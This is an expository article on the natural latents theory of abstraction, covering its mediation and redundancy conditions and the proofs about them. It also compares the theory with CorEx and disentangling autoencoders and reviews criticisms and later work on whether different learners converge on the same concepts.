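Most realistic examples are approximate. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed states of regions far enough apart are nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect temperature to be approximately a natural latent.

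How the data are grouped matters too. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the next 500 as X₂. CorEx's data might be grouped in the same way. One survey statement is a poor guide to a person's extraversion, but two sets of five statements might give similar estimates of it.

### Why any other mediator must contain it

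Suppose Λ is Alice's natural latent and Y is any mediator Bob might use. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Y, so Y must contain whatever information they share. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so Λ is part of that shared information, and Y must determine it.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the result using entropy and mutual information. For two observed variables, the claim is

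H(Λ|Y) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|Y) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once Y is known. On the right are Y's mediation error and Λ's two redundancy errors. The inequality follows in three steps:

1. The uncertainty H(Λ|Y) equals I(Λ; X₁|Y) + H(Λ|X₁, Y). The last term is at most H(Λ|X₁), since knowing Y as well cannot add uncertainty.
2. Λ and X₂ together have at least as much information about X₁ as Λ alone, so I(Λ; X₁|Y) is at most I(X₂; X₁|Y) + I(Λ; X₁|X₂, Y).
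3. The last of these terms cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ that remains once X₂ is known, which is at most H(Λ|X₂).

If both conditions hold exactly, the right side is zero and Y determines Λ. If they hold approximately, Y determines Λ to within the sum of the errors.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch determines its own majority result, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The inequality then implies that the bias leaves an average of at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority result.

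Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his hidden variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too.

The theory guarantees that Bob can reconstruct Λ from his variable, but Alice may not be able to reconstruct Bob's variable from Λ, because it may contain a great deal more. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

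Even then, the two learners may have different individual factors. If the pair (size, brightness) is a natural latent, so is the pair of their 45-degree mixtures, because each pair determines the other. The theorem therefore does not solve the rotation problem. Jenner and colleagues had made a similar criticism of Wentworth's earlier results, which defined all the redundant information without dividing it into separate concepts.

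### When there is no natural latent

Many distributions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two variables are independent once that common value is known.

Two fair coins that agree 90% of the time fail this test. Only a constant function of one coin always equals a function of the other. A constant leaves all 0.53 bits of dependence between the coins. A copy of the first coin removes the dependence, but knowing the second coin still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the copy. No variable calculated from the two coins has a total error below 0.47 bits.

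The XOR example has no natural latent either. Any two of its variables are independent, so only a constant could meet the redundancy condition, and a constant explains none of the total correlation.

A weaker version of redundancy allows Λ to be partly random. It requires only that either observed variable adds almost no information about Λ once the other is known. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent. If each observed variable determines Λ, they call it a deterministic natural latent. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they note that the stochastic kind is relatively easy to look for in data, because researchers can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

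They also believed they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with at most nine times the error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report a fatal flaw in that proof.

In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. He had developed it with language models and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. For any two observed variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic Λ such that

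I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂) ≤ C × the total error of any stochastic latent.

Lorell's first value for C was 1,771, and contributors soon reduced it to 96. Even at 96, if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the bound guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly the entropy of a fair coin flip. The true constant may be much smaller. Lorell's tests suggested a value near 2, and another contributor showed that it cannot be below about 1.948.

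### What CorEx leaves out

Wentworth and Lorell measure the mediation error as the divergence between the actual distribution and one in which the observed variables are independent given Λ. This error is the conditional total correlation, TC(X|Λ), as *Natural Latent Maximizes Sum of Mutual Information With Each Observable* points out. If Λ is a constant, the error is TC(X).

The connection with CorEx then follows from the definitions. The total correlation that a factor explains is TC(X) minus the factor's mediation error.

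A single factor that explains everything is therefore a mediator, and every mediator gets the same maximum score, TC(X). With two observed variables, a copy of X₁ already reaches this maximum:

TC(X; X₁) = H(X₁) + I(X₂; X₁) − H(X₁) = I(X₁; X₂) = TC(X).

Suppose two people correctly record the same flip of a fair coin, and each also flips a private coin and records the result. Let X₁ be the first person's two results and X₂ the second person's. The total correlation of X₁ and X₂ is 1 bit.

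| Factor Y | Correlation explained | Mediation error | Uncertainty about Y given X₁ | Uncertainty about Y given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The shared coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X₁ | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| All three coins | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The shared coin is the only natural latent in the table, but the CorEx objective gives the two factors that include private coins the same score as the shared coin. One run could therefore return the shared coin and another a copy of X₁.

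The tie arises because the objective charges only once for each bit that a factor stores. If Y is calculated from the data, CorEx's score is

I(X₁; Y) + … + I(Xₙ; Y) − H(Y),

while the sum of the redundancy errors is

n H(Y) − [I(X₁; Y) + … + I(Xₙ; Y)].

A private coin does not change the CorEx score, but with two observed variables it adds 2 − 1 = 1 bit to the redundancy errors.

Limiting the number of values a factor can take may break the tie. If Y can have only two values, it cannot store both the shared coin and a private coin. Any mediator must determine the shared coin, so the only two-valued mediator is the shared coin itself, apart from relabeling. With four values, a copy of X₁ is possible again. A limit that matches the natural latent can remove the extra information, but the user would have to know the right number of values in advance.

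*Natural Latent Maximizes Sum of Mutual Information With Each Observable* recommends a related approach for factors calculated from the data, which is to fix the entropy of Λ and maximize I(X₁; Λ) + … + I(Xₙ; Λ). This reduces both kinds of error as far as the fixed entropy allows. Allowing more entropy can lower the mediation error but raise the redundancy errors. In the example, an entropy of 1 bit would select the shared coin. Here too, the user must choose the right amount of information, and the approach cannot produce a natural latent when none exists.

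When a natural latent does exist, the theorem still implies that any single CorEx factor that explains all the total correlation must determine that latent. Two perfect runs would therefore share that information, though each could also store other information. But in practice, a CorEx model usually has several factors and leaves some dependence unexplained. In the 2014 version, each factor can mediate only among the variables in its own group, so the guarantee would have to apply within each group.

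### What the autoencoder penalty leaves out

The penalty on TC(Z) in β-TCVAE and FactorVAE measures dependence within the code, while mediation and redundancy concern how the code relates to the data. A code of independent noise minimizes the penalty but explains none of TC(X), so the penalty does not impose mediation. It doesn't impose redundancy either. If the two dimensions of a code store the shared coin and the first person's private coin, their total correlation is zero, but X₂ does not determine the private coin.

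The rest of the VAE objective does encourage mediation through the lower bound on the CorEx objective that Gao and colleagues derived. But it has no term that requires each pixel or image patch to determine the code.

However, the penalty can affect which description of a natural latent an autoencoder learns. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both record the same two coins, which agree 90% of the time. The pair of coins is a natural latent, and so is the first coin together with a variable for whether the coins agree. The two descriptions are equivalent under the theorem, but the penalty is lower for the second.

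### Who chooses the observed variables?

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Jenner and colleagues raised this problem for Wentworth's earlier definitions. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right of it. Their positions then share information. But a physicist could describe the same system by the particles' center of mass and the distance between them, and these two variables may share none.

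The earlier example of body measurements shows the size of the effect. Height and foot length share 0.74 bits. If the observed variables are instead their sum and difference, they share no information, so a constant is a mediator.

Wentworth replied that the physical world supplies a preferred division, because things mostly influence what is near them in space and time. Someone observing five distant places would not normally receive data that mixed all five together. Changing the description within one place is harmless because it doesn't alter the information that place shares with others. One of the critics then questioned whether reasonable descriptions can always be split into local ones, because physicists often describe many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it.

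Locality seems to be a better guide for dividing some kinds of data than others. Patches of a photograph have positions, so it makes sense to divide them by location. Survey answers have no positions, and the choice of questions depends on the people who wrote the survey.

Learners may also receive different observations. *Abstractions Are Not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first might form the concept "blue", but supporters of the hypothesis would probably attribute this to the second system's camera rather than conclude that color is an unnatural abstraction. Under the 2025 theorem, the two systems would need to make the same predictions about some shared variables, such as the brightness of different parts of the scene, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree about color.

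Even a small difference in predictions can matter. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a natural latent for one distribution may fail for another that is almost identical. It also gives a partial fix, which constructs the latents in a particular way and limits how far they can differ, but this limit weakens as the number of variables grows.

### From one latent to several concepts

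People use many overlapping concepts, while a natural latent puts all the shared information into one variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses this by using a separate hidden variable for each set of observed variables that needs one. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. One hidden variable describes the shape that all the clusters share, others give the centers of the two groups, and others give the centers of the individual clusters.

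A model is scored on any set of observed variables by comparing the set's entropy with the sum of the entropies of all the hidden variables that contribute to the set, each conditional on those above it. The sum can never be lower than the set's entropy, and a perfect model makes the two equal for every set.

This score breaks the tie in the example with private coins. A perfect model has one hidden variable for the shared coin and one for each private coin. Only the shared coin and the second private coin contribute to X₂, and their total entropy is 2 bits, the same as that of X₂. If the hidden variable shared by both records is instead a copy of X₁, it contributes 2 bits to X₂ and the second private coin adds another. The total is then 3 bits, so this model is not perfect.

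Two perfect models agree on certain collections of hidden variables. Each collection consists of the hidden variable for some set of observed variables and every hidden variable that contributes to a larger set containing that set. The collection in either model determines the corresponding collection in the other. For the clusters, the models would agree on a cluster's center, its group's center and the shared shape taken together, but not necessarily on the cluster's center alone.

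Agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation thus comes closer to a theory of separate concepts. But a perfect model exists only if each observed variable determines every hidden variable that contributes to it. A single point only roughly determines its cluster's center, so the model of the clusters is approximate. The theory has a more general result for approximate models, with a weaker guarantee.

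### Would real learners meet the conditions?

The theorem applies to any learner whose hidden variable is a mediator, but it does not show that real learners use mediators, let alone natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer informal reasons to expect natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should suit a system that can pass only limited information from one observation to the prediction of another. It is also the largest variable that every observation determines, so it should suit a system with unreliable inputs. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no theorem yet showed that training or evolution would produce such abstractions.

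They also noted that information theory does not account for how hard something is to compute. An encrypted message may determine the original text exactly, even though nobody can recover that text in practice. Similarly, Alice's variable could be a function of Bob's that neither of them could feasibly calculate. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it.

Jenner and colleagues were also concerned that there had still been no major empirical tests almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run some relatively simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, and that he used experiments to guide the theory, not to produce a defensible proof of it. He also thought it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing while the details of the theory were unsettled. *Natural Latents*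 cites language learning and similarities between neural networks as evidence of convergence, but does not test whether any trained model contains a natural latent.

More recent theory suggests that convergence depends on the kind of model a learner uses. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) represents a learner's model of the world as a transducer, which has hidden states and gives the probability of each observation after each action. If the models can take any form, two of them can behave identically without having even approximately the same structure.

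Cifuentes obtains positive results for two restricted kinds of transducer. In a predictive transducer, the current state, the action and the observation determine the next state. In a linear transducer, the states are vectors and the updates are linear. For linear transducers with finite-dimensional behavior, the smallest models of similar behavior all map approximately onto a common model, and the error grows in proportion to the difference in behavior. Predictive transducers have a similar guarantee under further conditions.

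The smallest linear model is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates, so this result doesn't determine the individual factors either. Applying it to neural networks also requires assuming that they contain such models. Earlier experiments found some evidence of predictive transducers in neural networks, but Cifuentes reports that none had found linear ones.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative to natural abstractions, based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both needed to swim fast, but both also inherited a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water with very different bodies. Likewise, learners may form similar abstractions because they have similar designs, data and goals, and the similarity may disappear when one of these changes.

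The post's main example is image recognition. An ordinary classifier and a person may both recognize an apple, yet changes the person barely notices can make the classifier identify the picture as a toaster. Training classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once brought their categories closer to human ones. An attacker could make such a classifier mistake a cloud for a mountain only by adding a dark outline and turning the cloud's white areas into what looked like snow. The human-like categories therefore depended on how the classifier processed images as well as on the photographs.

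The post accepts that natural latents are one important source of convergence, but not that they determine which abstractions a particular learner will use. One reader replied that the pressures behind natural abstractions, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, apply to almost every learner. Comparing learners with the same data but very different designs would help decide between these views, if the comparison included unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. The classifier that could mistake an apple for a toaster would appear to share the human concept if tested only on ordinary photographs.
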